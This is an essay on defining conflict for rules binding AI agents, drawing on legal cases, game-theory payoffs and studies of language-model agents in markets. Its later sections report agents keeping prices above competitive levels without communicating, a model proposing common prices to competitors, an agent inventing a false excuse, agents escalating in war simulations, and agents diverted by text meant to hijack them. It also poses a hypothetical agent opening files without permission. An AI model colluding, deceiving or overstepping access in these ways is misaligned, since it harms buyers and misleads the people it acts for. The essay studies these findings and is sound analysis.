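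Hickeringill's gunfire is hard to classify under the narrow version of the hostile-act definition. He fired from his own land and hit nothing that belonged to Keeble, so a rule that mentions only force against people and their property would not cover him. Calling the gunfire sabotage solves this only if Keeble had a right to run his pond undisturbed. Holt held that he did, because running the decoy was a kind of trade and ducks in the pond were in Keeble's possession even if he did not own them. In the 1890s, the House of Lords treated the decision as one about nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with someone's use of land, and on that reading it has little to do with competition.

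### Loss-making freight rates

The shipowners in a Victorian dispute over the tea trade ruined their rival without using force. The Spectator's 1888 news item *On Saturday last, Lord Coleridge delivered judgment in an action* reports that firms trading with China formed a "Conference" in April 1884 to regulate freight rates. The Mogul Steamship Company belonged to it at first, but the other members excluded it in 1885. According to *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co* (1888), they wanted a monopoly of the tea trade from China to keep rates up, and they gave a 5% rebate to merchants who shipped tea only with them. National Museums Liverpool's catalogue entry *Mogul Steamship Company Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Company and Others* records that they also offered loss-making rates to tea shippers at the port of Hankow.

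Mogul sued and lost in three courts. In *Mogul Steamship* (1889), the Court of Appeal described the members' conduct as "a war of competition" within their own trade. The court answered the argument that ill will could make such a war wrongful by saying that the members had intended no harm beyond what wanting all the tea freight for themselves necessarily involved.

That is a large exception. Only so much tea left China each year, so wanting to carry all of it meant wanting to shut Mogul out of the trade. The loss-making rates also made sense only if Mogul eventually gave up. It is hard to see how the broad version of the hostile-act definition could exclude them.

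The House of Lords agreed in December 1891 that Mogul had no right to sue. But most of the judges in *Mogul Steamship* also thought that the Conference's members could not have enforced their agreement against one another, and Lord Watson said that any of them could withdraw. The lack of enforcement was a handicap for the Conference if its members were in the position of the two sellers who earned 8 each and could get 15 by undercutting.

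British competition law would now forbid such a cartel. Tea merchants and tea drinkers stood to pay for it, but the court was hearing a claim by an excluded shipowner who had once been a member.

### Cigarettes below cost

A century later, the US Supreme Court focused on buyers in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993). The Brooke Group, then known as Liggett, was a cigarette maker whose share of the American market had fallen from more than 20% to little more than 2% by 1980. It saved itself by selling generic cigarettes in plain packs, at a list price about 30% below that of branded ones. By early 1984 these had over 4% of the market. Many of the smokers who switched had been buying Brown & Williamson's brands, so Brown & Williamson launched its own generics and offered wholesalers larger rebates. Liggett tried five times to beat the rebates and failed.

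Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices, so that smokers would have less reason to give up expensive brands. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial judge tripled to $148.8 million as the law required. He then decided that the evidence could not support the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three.

A plaintiff in such a case has to prove that the rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs, and that the rival had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses by later charging more than a competitive price. According to the official summary of the decision, a reasonable jury could have found that Brown & Williamson intended to harm competition and sold below cost for 18 months. Liggett still lost, because nothing suggested that Brown & Williamson was likely to gain the power to raise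 the price of generics above a competitive level. Annual sales of generics grew from 2.8 billion cigarettes in 1981 to 80 billion by 1989.

The reasoning is that a price cut benefits buyers if the seller never recovers its losses, however much the cut hurts the rival. In the market above, suppose one seller charges 1 for a year and serves every buyer. It sells 9 units and loses 9, while buyers gain 40.5 instead of the 32 they would gain at a price of 2. The combined gain is 31.5, only 0.5 below the maximum. If the other seller closes and the survivor then charges 6, it earns 16 a year and recovers its loss in about seven months. At that price, buyers gain 24 a year less than at a price of 2.

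A failed scheme of this sort can still harm buyers. If the survivor expected a new competitor after six months, it could expect to recover only 8 of the 9 it had lost. A lawsuit would fail because the survivor had no prospect of full recovery, even though buyers would have gained 8.5 in the first year and lost 12 in the next six months. The second requirement is a simple way to avoid punishing genuine price cuts, and it doesn't measure exactly what buyers gain or lose.

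Suppose each unit of cigarettes in the example also does 5 worth of harm to people who don't buy cigarettes but breathe the smoke. The cartel's 4 units then produce a total of 24 − 20 = 4, and the price war's 8 units produce 32 − 40 = −8. The best possible output is 3 units, for a total of 4.5, so the cartel is close to the best outcome and the price war is again the wasteful one. The verdict has now reversed twice, first when we added buyers and then when we added bystanders, although the sellers have done nothing different.

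| | Means | Intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeble | Gunfire was wrongful; a better decoy would not have been | Keeble alleged malice | He did not have to prove how many ducks he lost |
| Mogul | Rebates and low rates were lawful | Wanting the whole trade was no wrong | Mogul's losses gave it no claim |
| Brooke Group | The price had to be below cost | Intent to harm competition was not enough | Recovery of the losses through higher prices had to be likely |

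English law makes an exception for groups. People who combine mainly to injure someone can be liable even if they use only lawful means. But the exception does not cover a group whose main purpose is to win business, as the Conference's was.

### Tackles and consent

A match with a fixed prize is constant-sum for players who care only about the prize, so every result is efficient, even though each player wants the other to lose. Under the broad hostile-act definition, every good serve in a tennis final is a hostile act, because the server means to leave her opponent worse off. Under the narrow definition, even a punch in a boxing match is not a hostile act, because both boxers have consented to fight.

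The courts have had to decide how far such consent goes. *R v Barnes*, a case summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, describes an amateur football match in which one player seriously injured another's leg with a sliding tackle. The player who made the tackle said it was hard but fair. The Court of Appeal overturned his criminal conviction in December 2004.

English law does not generally let people consent to bodily harm. In *Regina v Barnes*, the court treated contact sports as an exception, but only for risks a player could reasonably be expected to have accepted. sports.legal's *Crossing the line* (2023) lists what a court should consider: the sport and level of play, the nature of the act, the force used, the risk of injury and the defendant's state of mind. Lord Woolf, who gave the judgment, thought sports should deal with most misconduct themselves. According to a page on criminal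 law in sport from Edge Hill University, incidents close to the play are unlikely to be crimes, even in amateur football.

Pendlebury's *Perceptions of Playing Culture in Sport* explains that Barnes was the first case in which a court acknowledged that players can consent to some contact outside the rules. Footballers expect some late tackles, and a player who makes one gives away a free kick but does not commit an assault. They do not expect an opponent to stamp on them while they are on the ground. In cases between these two, experienced players may disagree about what they have accepted, so anyone who applies the narrow version has to decide what a reasonable player would expect.

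Deception in sport raises the same difficulty. A footballer may deceive an opponent by pretending to pass left and then going right, because feints are part of the game, but one who falls over and pretends that somebody tripped him cheats by deceiving the referee. If the dive wins him a penalty and the match, it only changes who gets the prize, so the outcome is as efficient as any other. A fair tackle that accidentally breaks a leg is inefficient ex post, because the injured player could have been spared without making the other worse off. The inefficiency definition therefore counts the accident as a conflict but not the dive. Ex ante, the fair tackle may be efficient too, if both players would rather play a game with tackling and its risks than one without.

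The players' consent does not always make a contest lawful. In the nineteenth century, English judges held bare-knuckle prize fights unlawful even though the fighters had agreed to them, partly because they threatened the public peace.

### Spectators

Two boxers who care about their health as well as their prize money can both gain by cheating the crowd. Suppose they are evenly matched, the winner gets 100, and each would give up 10 to avoid the pain of the fight. An honest fight is then worth an expected 50 − 10 = 40 to each. If they instead agree on a winner beforehand, pull their punches and share the money, each gets 50.

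If we count only the boxers, the honest fight is a conflict under the inefficiency definition and the fixed fight is not. The cartel case has the same structure, with buyers in place of spectators. If the spectators would gain 60 from an honest fight and nothing from one they knew to be fixed, the honest fight produces a total of 140 and the fixed one only 100. If the spectators could pay the boxers 24 extra to fight honestly, the boxers would get 52 each and the spectators would keep 36.

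But if nobody finds out, the spectators may enjoy the fixed fight just as much. It then produces 160 and is efficient even with everyone counted. It still counts as fraud under the narrow version of the hostile-act definition, because the boxers sold tickets to a contest and did not hold one.

### Doping

In doping, the competitors harm one another and themselves. Suppose two equally good runners compete for a prize of 100. Taking a drug does damage to a runner's health equivalent to losing 20. If only one runner takes it, that runner's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. If both take it, their chances are equal again. The table shows the runners' expected payoffs, with the first runner's listed first.

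| | Second stays clean | Second dopes |
|---|---|---|
| First stays clean | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| First dopes | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each runner gains 10 by taking the drug, whatever the other does. Both therefore dope and expect 30 each, though they would have expected 50 each if neither had. The prize is constant-sum, so the loss comes from the damage to their health.

The inefficiency definition counts this as a conflict whether or not the rules ban the drug. The narrow hostile-act definition does not if the rules allow the drug and both runners take it openly, because neither has deceived anybody. It does if the rules ban the drug and both take it in secret, because each is defrauding the other. If instead a banned drug is harmless and only one runner takes it, the expected payoffs are 80 and 20. This outcome is efficient, so only the hostile-act definition counts it as a conflict.

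Extra training can have the same payoffs as doping. If the time and exhaustion lower each runner's payoff by 20, and the training gives the same advantage as the drug, both runners will train harder and end up worse off. Most people admire hard training and condemn doping, but the inefficiency definition classifies them the same way if only the runners' payoffs count.

Counting spectators may change whether doping is Pareto inefficient. If they would gain 50 from watching both runners go faster, the doped race is worth 60 to the runners and 50 to the spectators, a total of 110, compared with 100 for the clean race. The spectators could then pay each runner 22 to take the drug, and everyone would prefer the doped race. If they would rather see what people can do without drugs, doping harms them as well as the runners. The case for a ban meant to protect athletes' health does not depend on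 which race spectators prefer.

### Why the broad definition fails

The broad version of the hostile-act definition fails in these cases because it classifies the second schoolmaster, the shipowners and anyone who tries to win a football match as aggressors. A rule against conflict based on this definition would forbid sellers from deliberately taking customers from a rival, and buyers in the example would be left with 8 instead of 32.

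If the definition exempted acts to which the other party had consented, it would no longer count sport as conflict, but it would still count market competition. Mogul never agreed that its rivals could force it to give up by carrying tea at a loss. Going into business doesn't imply consent to competition in the way that playing football implies consent to tackles, because a footballer can choose not to play, while a shipowner has to earn a living and every trade has competitors. Saying that the shipowner consented to being undercut would only mean that undercutting is allowed, which is what the definition was supposed to decide.

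A second way to repair the broad version is to count only acts whose final aim is to harm someone. Suppose a banker who hates the village barber opens a shop next door, cuts hair at a loss, and closes it once the barber has moved away. The banker's acts would count, and the shipowners' would not, because they wanted money. But most thefts would not count either, since a man who steals a violin to sell it doesn't care whether its owner suffers.

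The narrow version still works, but it relies on judges to decide what people are entitled to and what they have agreed to. It prohibits the gunfire, the stamp on a fallen player, the fixed fight and the secret use of a banned drug. It allows the better decoy, the rebates, the fair tackle and the banker's cheap haircuts, though some people will find the last of these hard to accept.

The narrow version also does not cover two sellers who openly agree to charge 6. They use no force and tell no lies, though their agreement costs buyers 24 compared with a price of 2 and gains the sellers only 16. That loss can justify a law against cartels even if the agreement is not a hostile act. If the sellers instead secretly agree on the sealed bids they send to a town, and declare that they prepared them independently, they commit fraud, and the narrow version applies.

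## AI agents in experiments and in use

Many AI agents consist of a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) and software that lets it act, for instance by setting prices or placing orders. Researchers who test such agents in an invented market set the payoffs themselves, as in the laboratory bargaining games, so they can calculate whether the agents wasted anything. When people use agents for real business, a log may record exactly what the agents did, but not what each outcome was worth.

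### Sellers that never agreed on a price

The two sellers who agreed to charge 6 had to communicate with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without communicating. In each run, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not send messages, and the researchers did not tell them how demand depended on price or that their competitor was a computer. In the prompt (the written instructions), the researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the competitor.

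The researchers tried two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The "profit prompt" included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the "undercutting prompt" included a statement that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more. With GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, meaning the prices at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The profit prompt led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, and to profits close to what one owner of both firms could earn. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, with a median of 1.72, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

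Because the researchers chose the demand formula, we can also calculate how much high prices cost the buyers. Each unit costs 1 to make. If both sellers charge p, each sells 100E/(1 + 2E) units, where E = e^(4(2 − p)). The standard measure of buyers' gains over buying nothing, for this kind of demand, is 25 ln(1 + 2E).

| Price charged by both | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
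| 1 (cost) | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |
| 1.473 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.72 (median for GPT-5.2) | 61.9 | 49.1 | 111.0 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

Raising the price from the competitive level to 1.72 costs buyers 22.4 and gains the sellers 17.3, so only 5.1 is wasted. Under the inefficiency definition, every row except the last is a conflict if only the sellers count. If buyers count too and can pay the sellers to charge less, every row except the first is a conflict, including the competitive price. No row involves a hostile act in the narrow sense.

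With the profit prompt, GPT-4 sometimes set prices above the monopoly level. If both sellers do this, a lower price would benefit both them and their customers, so the outcome is Pareto inefficient whether or not customers are counted.

The agents also wrote plans for the next round, and the researchers searched these plans for mentions of price wars. Of the 239 sentences they found, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its next price again. The new prices were substantially higher, which suggests such plans helped keep prices up. Agents also tended to cut their prices after a competitor did, though this effect faded over several rounds.

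If an agent cuts its price to punish a competitor for undercutting it, the broad version of the hostile-act definition counts the cut as hostile even though buyers benefit, while the narrow version does not.

Other experiments found weaker effects. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below the competitive level.

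The number of sellers also affects collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports ten runs for each market size, using a smaller DeepSeek model. Markets with two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, those with three took 208, and those with four took 542. Markets with five never reached it within 1,000 rounds. Experiments with two sellers are therefore a poor guide to markets with many.

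### High prices that waste nothing

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes all the sales. The sellers' joint profit is proportional to price minus cost, which implies that buyers take the same quantity at any price up to the ceiling. A high price therefore moves money from buyers to sellers without wasting anything. It is not a conflict under the inefficiency definition, even if buyers are counted, or under the narrow hostile-act definition.

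Whether prices stayed high depended on how the researchers set up the agents. Agents that read a full record, including the competitor's prices, and chose a price every round could keep prices high. Other agents received only summaries of their own past profits and chose the odds of charging each possible price for the next 25 rounds. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level. In some mixed pairs, one agent held a high price while the other learned to sell just below it. The first sometimes cut its price to win back sales, but both prices could stay above cost. An inspector who read only the agents' prompts could miss the cause of the high prices.

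Programs other than language models can do this too. Bichler and colleagues also tested older learning algorithms, most of which moved towards competitive prices. But when two copies of one algorithm competed, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the ceiling.

Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions where two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. If both bid low, the auctioneer gets less money, but nothing is wasted because the item still goes to someone who values it just as much.

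Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up a market, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several products to sell. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* describes a more explicit attempt to avoid competition. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its competitors. Like the two sellers' open agreement to charge 6, such a proposal is not a narrow hostile act.

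There is also evidence from real markets, although it concerns simpler programs. Hammond and colleagues report that many German petrol stations began using automatic pricing software in 2017, and that adopting it increased margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. Drivers therefore paid more, but the increase in margins doesn't measure how much value the higher prices wasted. If drivers bought nearly as much petrol as before, most of what they lost went to the stations.

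### Waste without hostility

Agents can also waste value when nobody profits from it. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull over to the right, as drivers do in America, and the other to the left, as they do in India. Another model described traffic scenes to them, and they chose how to respond. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this extra training failed in 2 of 40.

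These drivers, like the hunters who both caught hares, would have done better with a shared plan, so the result is a conflict only under the inefficiency definition. Hammond and colleagues class it as miscoordination because both drivers had the same goal. The researchers created the mismatch on purpose, so the result does not show how often real vehicles would fail this way.

Shared resources are harder to manage because the agents' interests partly clash. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues summarise, agents fished in a shared lake, grazed animals on a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Newer models may do much better or worse.

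Survival is not quite the same as efficiency. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 fish. The fish they leave each month double by the next, up to a limit of 100. If each agent takes 10 fish a month, the lake refills every time and each catches 120 in a year. If each takes 20 in the first month, they empty the lake and catch nothing more. They have wasted most of what they could have caught, although nobody has stolen anything.

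If each agent takes only 5 a month, the fish survive, but each agent catches 60 in the year. If fishing ends after twelve months and nobody else has any use for the lake, the agents do best by taking 10 each for eleven months and 20 each in the last. Each then catches 130, and no fish are left. A test that checked only whether the fish survived would fail this efficient plan, though it would pass the wasteful one.

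According to Hammond and colleagues, when one agent takes too much from a shared resource, such as a fishery, others often respond by taking more themselves. They may be punishing the first agent or trying to get their share before nothing is left. The broad version counts their fishing as hostile if they mean to punish, but a record of their catches looks the same whichever motive they have.

### Agents that shop for people

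In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for fictional restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers valued an order at twice the average price of the items the customer wanted, or at zero if it lacked any required item or feature, such as outdoor seating. They then subtracted the price paid and added up the results for all customers.

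When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, especially with longer lists of search results. In one market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more time to work.

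The agents also favored the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and almost never choosing the third.

These figures measure customers' losses, which are not the same as waste. Suppose an order is worth 20 to a customer and costs either of two restaurants 5 to prepare. The first offers it for 12 and the second for 8. If the agent accepts the first offer, the customer gains 8 and the first restaurant gains 7. If it waits for the second, the customer gains 12 and the second restaurant gains 3. The total is 15 either way, so accepting the worse offer is Pareto efficient.

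But suppose the first restaurant has no outdoor seating, which the customer requires. The customer then pays 12 for something worth nothing, the restaurant gains 7, and the total is −5. Everyone would have been better off if the customer had ordered from the second restaurant for 8 and paid the first 7.50 in compensation. To measure how much the agents wasted, one would have to separate bad matches from high prices and know what each order cost the business.

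If agents nearly always take the first offer, businesses also have a reason to spend money on replying faster instead of improving what they sell. Two restaurants that spend equally on speed may end up in the same competitive position as before. Their spending would then be wasted, like that of a thief and an owner who spend equally on ladders and locks, but neither restaurant would have committed a hostile act.

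Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 Anthropic employees, who each received $100 to spend. In December 2025, the agents interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market but carried out the trades from only one, in which every agent used its model Claude Opus 4.5. In that version, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

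Most of the items therefore probably remained unsold. As with the used cars, this does not show that the agents missed worthwhile deals. One could look for missed deals by comparing the prices people gave in their interviews, but the interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and few people can list everything they might buy if they saw it.

In two of the other versions, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus averaged about two more deals each. This doesn't mean that Haiku agents missed deals that nobody else made, because Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. All four versions produced 782 deals in total, so the three others averaged about 199, more than the 186 in the version that counted. But one of those three also used only Opus, so we can't tell from these averages whether weaker agents reduced the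 total number of deals.

The effect on prices is clearer. Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. In one case, a broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller both times. The $27 difference only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so neither price makes the sale inefficient. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. People with weaker agents can therefore lose money without noticing and without being in a conflict under either definition.

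A completed deal can also be a mistake. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. If he had no use for a second board and a colleague would have liked it, the purchase was inefficient, even though both agents did what they were supposed to and nobody was cheated.

### Hostile acts with little or no measurable loss

Bansal and colleagues also tested how agents respond to dishonest businesses, which used false credentials, invented reviews or text intended to take control of a customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to manipulate, and some attacks diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

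The false credentials are fraud under the narrow version when they work. When they fail, nobody has lost anything, which raises the same difficulty as B's attempt on a locked shed. Even successful fraud may waste nothing. If two restaurants are equally good and have the same costs and prices, a lie that moves an order from one to the other leaves the customer no worse off and gives one restaurant what the other loses, so only the hostile-act definition counts the lie as a conflict.

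The researchers wrote these lies themselves, so the experiment shows how easily agents are deceived but not how often they lie. In Anthropic's market, an agent made up an excuse without being told to. While arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human. The two employees later went ahead with the outing.

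The statement was false, but it is hard to call fraud because the agent gained nothing by it and nobody relied on it. Anyone who applies the hostile-act definition to AI agents must decide whether all false statements count or only those that could affect what somebody agrees to. If they all count, many harmless conversations will count as conflicts.

Agents have also carried out attacks in simulations of international politics. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents controlled eight invented countries. All five language models tested showed some form of escalation, even when peaceful options were available, and arms races developed from neutral starting conditions. This is evidence that such agents may choose hostile acts, but not of how they would behave if real lives were at stake.

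A list of attacks and weapons purchases is weaker evidence of conflict under the inefficiency definition than under the hostile-acts definition, because it does not show what each simulated country valued.

This problem is worse outside experiments, because no designer has set the payoffs. Suppose a company's agent opens confidential files on another company's server without permission and changes nothing. A log may show when it entered and which files it opened. The files' owner may have lost nothing, or may lose a great deal next year if a competitor uses the information. The agent's user may have gained from the files or never looked at them. Investigators could establish that the agent broke in long before they could tell whether the outcome was Pareto inefficient.

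The log may still leave doubt about whether the act was hostile. If the server's owner had given the agent a password for one folder and the agent opened another, investigators would need to know what the owner had agreed to. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested raise a different problem, because they sent each other no messages. A log would show no agreement, threat or lie, even while their customers were paying far more than the competitive price.

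## What the mismatches mean for rules that bind AI agents

Someone who writes rules for an AI agent has to decide in advance what the agent may do, while an investigator who cannot tell from a log whether an agent committed a hostile act can leave the case open. The two definitions of conflict suggest two simple rules: never let an interaction end off the Pareto frontier, and never commit a hostile act.

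### A rule against inefficient outcomes

An agent cannot always obey the first rule, because the outcome also depends on what others do. In the stag hunt, if the other hunter goes after hare, the agent breaks the rule whichever animal it hunts, because both would have done better by catching the stag together.

A more lenient version would require an efficient outcome only when the agent can bring one about. But an agent that follows this version is easy to exploit. Suppose an agent manages Anil's farm, and Bala sprays the harsh pesticide. If the agent sprays too, both farmers get 2, which is inefficient. If it keeps to mild control, Anil gets 1 and Bala gets 4, which is efficient. The agent therefore has to tolerate the spraying, and once Bala knows this, Bala can spray every year.

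The rule also allows theft and coercion that waste nothing. An agent may steal A's pump for a user who values it more than A does, and it may win territory with an ultimatum if the other side gives in. Two agents that follow the rule cannot credibly threaten each other with a fight, because carrying out the threat would break the rule. But an agent that follows the rule has to give in to a credible threat from someone who does not.

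The rule's requirements for sellers depend on whose payoffs it counts. If it counts only the sellers' payoffs, it forbids their agents from undercutting each other and so requires a cartel. If it also counts the buyers' payoffs, it forbids the cartel, as long as a bargain with the buyers is available. The agents then need to know what the buyers would pay, which sellers are often still trying to find out.

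### Refusing an unfair share

A rule that forbids an agent from ever causing an inefficient outcome requires it to accept any demand, however greedy. Suppose two agents can share 10 if they agree on a division and get nothing if they don't. A fair share is 5 each, but one of them demands 8. Refusing would leave both worse off than a split of 8 and 2, so the rule requires the other agent to accept 2. It would also have to accept 0.01, so an opponent who knows about the rule has no reason to offer more.

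Refusing every unfair demand would discourage greed, but it would also lose every deal in which the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. A compromise is to refuse some of the time. If the other side asks for its fair share of 5, it gets 5 for certain. If it demands 8 and the agent accepts with probability p, it can expect 8p, which is less than 5 when p is below 5/8. With p = 0.6, for example, it can expect 4.8.

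Larger demands require more refusals. The last column shows how much the two sides lose on average, at the limit, if one makes the demand anyway.

| Demand | Accept with probability just under | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 1.67 |
| 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 2.86 |
| 8 | 5/8 (63%) | 3.75 |
| 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 4.44 |

The idea follows a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. Clifton lists it among the approaches that might help AI systems avoid incompatible commitments. If one side sincerely believes 6 is fair, the two sides lose only about one deal in six, whereas a flat refusal would lose every deal.

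Every refusal breaks a rule against inefficient outcomes, because it leaves both sides with nothing. But the policy of refusing may waste nothing, since an opponent who understands it will ask for 5, which the agent always accepts. So whether the policy breaks the rule depends on whether the rule applies to single outcomes or to policies. Even as a policy, refusing is wasteful against an opponent who cannot learn or has already committed to demanding 8. The agent also has to convince the opponent in advance that it will sometimes refuse. Once the opponent has demanded 8, the agent is better off taking the remaining 2 than getting nothing, so a clever opponent may expect it to give in.

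### A rule against hostile acts

A rule that forbids only narrow hostile acts protects A's pump and lets an agent turn down an offer of 2 out of 10. But it doesn't prevent waste. A buying agent can obey the rule all summer while refusing to offer more than 35 for a pump that is worth 100 to its user. Two agents can also obey it while holding out for years over a patent licence, as can five agents that empty a lake.

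The broad version covers some of these cases, but as the tea shipping dispute showed, it would also forbid an agent from taking customers from a competitor. It might even forbid the partial refusals described above, because they are meant to leave a greedy opponent with less.

A rule-writer who chooses the narrow version still has to say which acts it covers. A list of examples will not be enough, because an agent will meet cases that aren't on it. Researchers have tried several general definitions, based on what separates people, what victims can resist, or what would have happened otherwise.

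### Boundaries and disagreement points

Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that game theory lacks the concept of a boundary. He means something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall around a computer network or a national border. Such a boundary doesn't depend only on the living system's own opinion.

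Critch's argument begins with the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks break down. The best-known theories of bargaining treat this point as fixed and use it to work out how two sides should divide their gains. But it can depend on what happened during the talks. If B threatens A, for example, A may go to the police instead of going home. Critch notes that John Nash wrote about this limitation three years after proposing one of these theories. A fallback is fixed only if something protects it, and for many people the protected fallback is their home.

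Nash's theory gives a way to calculate what such protection is worth. It selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if talks fail. If A and B can share 10 and would otherwise get nothing, each gets 5. Suppose B can credibly threaten to smash 4 worth of A's property if talks fail, without losing anything himself. A's fallback drops to −4. If her share is a, the theory maximises (a + 4)(10 − a), which gives a = 3 and leaves B with 7. B smashes nothing and the division is efficient, but A gets 2 less than she would have without the threat.

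Boundaries therefore help explain why a threat can be wrong even when it wastes nothing. The threat worsens the other side's fallback. Boundaries also allow competition. The shipowners who drove Mogul out of the tea trade did not touch its ships, and Mogul could still leave with everything it owned.

It is hard to decide where the boundaries are. Critch suggests asking whether a physical barrier already protects each side, then whether a social convention does, and then whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing what position they would be in. These questions are easy to answer for a locked shed but much harder for Cyprus, where the two sides disagree about which line the soldiers ought to respect. Critch observes that wars are almost entirely about violating old boundaries and drawing new ones.

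Many things also cross boundaries harmlessly. Hickeringill's gunfire carried over Keeble's fence, but the sound of a piano would have too. And people open their boundaries for particular purposes, so someone who lets in a plumber has not given him permission to read her letters. An agent that follows Critch's idea still needs to know what each person has agreed to let in.

### Threats that a victim could resist

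In an online debate about how to define aggression for AI systems, one participant distinguished aggression that a victim can resist from aggression that a victim cannot. In one example, a man points a gun at a woman and demands her passwords, and she hands them over. She could technically have refused, so under this distinction the threat counts as resistible.

Critics objected that a ban on aggression would be far too narrow if it left out such a case, and that the distinction blamed victims for not being braver. They also asked whether an attack would be acceptable if one person in the world could resist it. The participant agreed that the example was odd and withdrew it.

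A threat works by leaving the victim a choice and making one option terrible. The state that received A's ultimatum, for example, could have fought instead of giving up land. A definition that depends on whether the victim could have refused will therefore tend to exclude threats in general.

Another critic argued that forbidding aggression would barely slow down an agent that wanted something it could get through aggression, because it would turn to social manipulation and succeed almost as quickly. The critic concluded that the only solution is to build agents that want good things. A defender of boundaries replied that an agent need not be mainly an optimiser, a system that looks for the best available way to reach its goal. It could put respect for boundaries first and pursue its goals only within them.

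The wording of a rule cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what kind of agent developers can train. But the objection does show a gap in the narrow list, which includes fraud but not manipulation without false statements. An agent could wait until somebody is tired, frighten them with a true but misleading story and then ask for a signature. It is hard to forbid this without also forbidding ordinary salesmanship. People draw the line using a detailed understanding of one another's rights and expectations, and an agent would need a similar understanding to apply the rule.

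### Harm compared with a default

Instead of classifying acts, a rule could forbid an agent to harm people. On the counterfactual definition, an act harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not done it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, measure such harm as the average of

max(0, Y₀ − Y₁)

where Y₁ is the result of the agent's decision and Y₀ is the result of a default decision. Each result is 1 if things go well and 0 if they go badly.

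Costless theft counts as counterfactual harm, since A would still have her pump if B had stayed away. But so does opening a cheaper workshop, because A would otherwise have kept her customers. A ban on counterfactual harm therefore has the same main fault as the broad hostile-act definition, and it also misses a failed break-in.

The verdict also depends on the default, which is what we compare the agent's behaviour with. A passer-by who does not know how to revive a stranger after a heart attack does not harm him by failing to do so, because we compare the passer-by with somebody who was never there. But we compare a hospital doctor with one who does her job, so she harms the patient if she walks away. To choose the right default for an AI agent, we have to know what it owes the people it deals with, which is much of what the definition was supposed to tell us.

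Counterfactual comparisons can also form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm* with an invented example in which doctors can give tuberculosis patients strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics or nothing. The numbers in brackets rank the results from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
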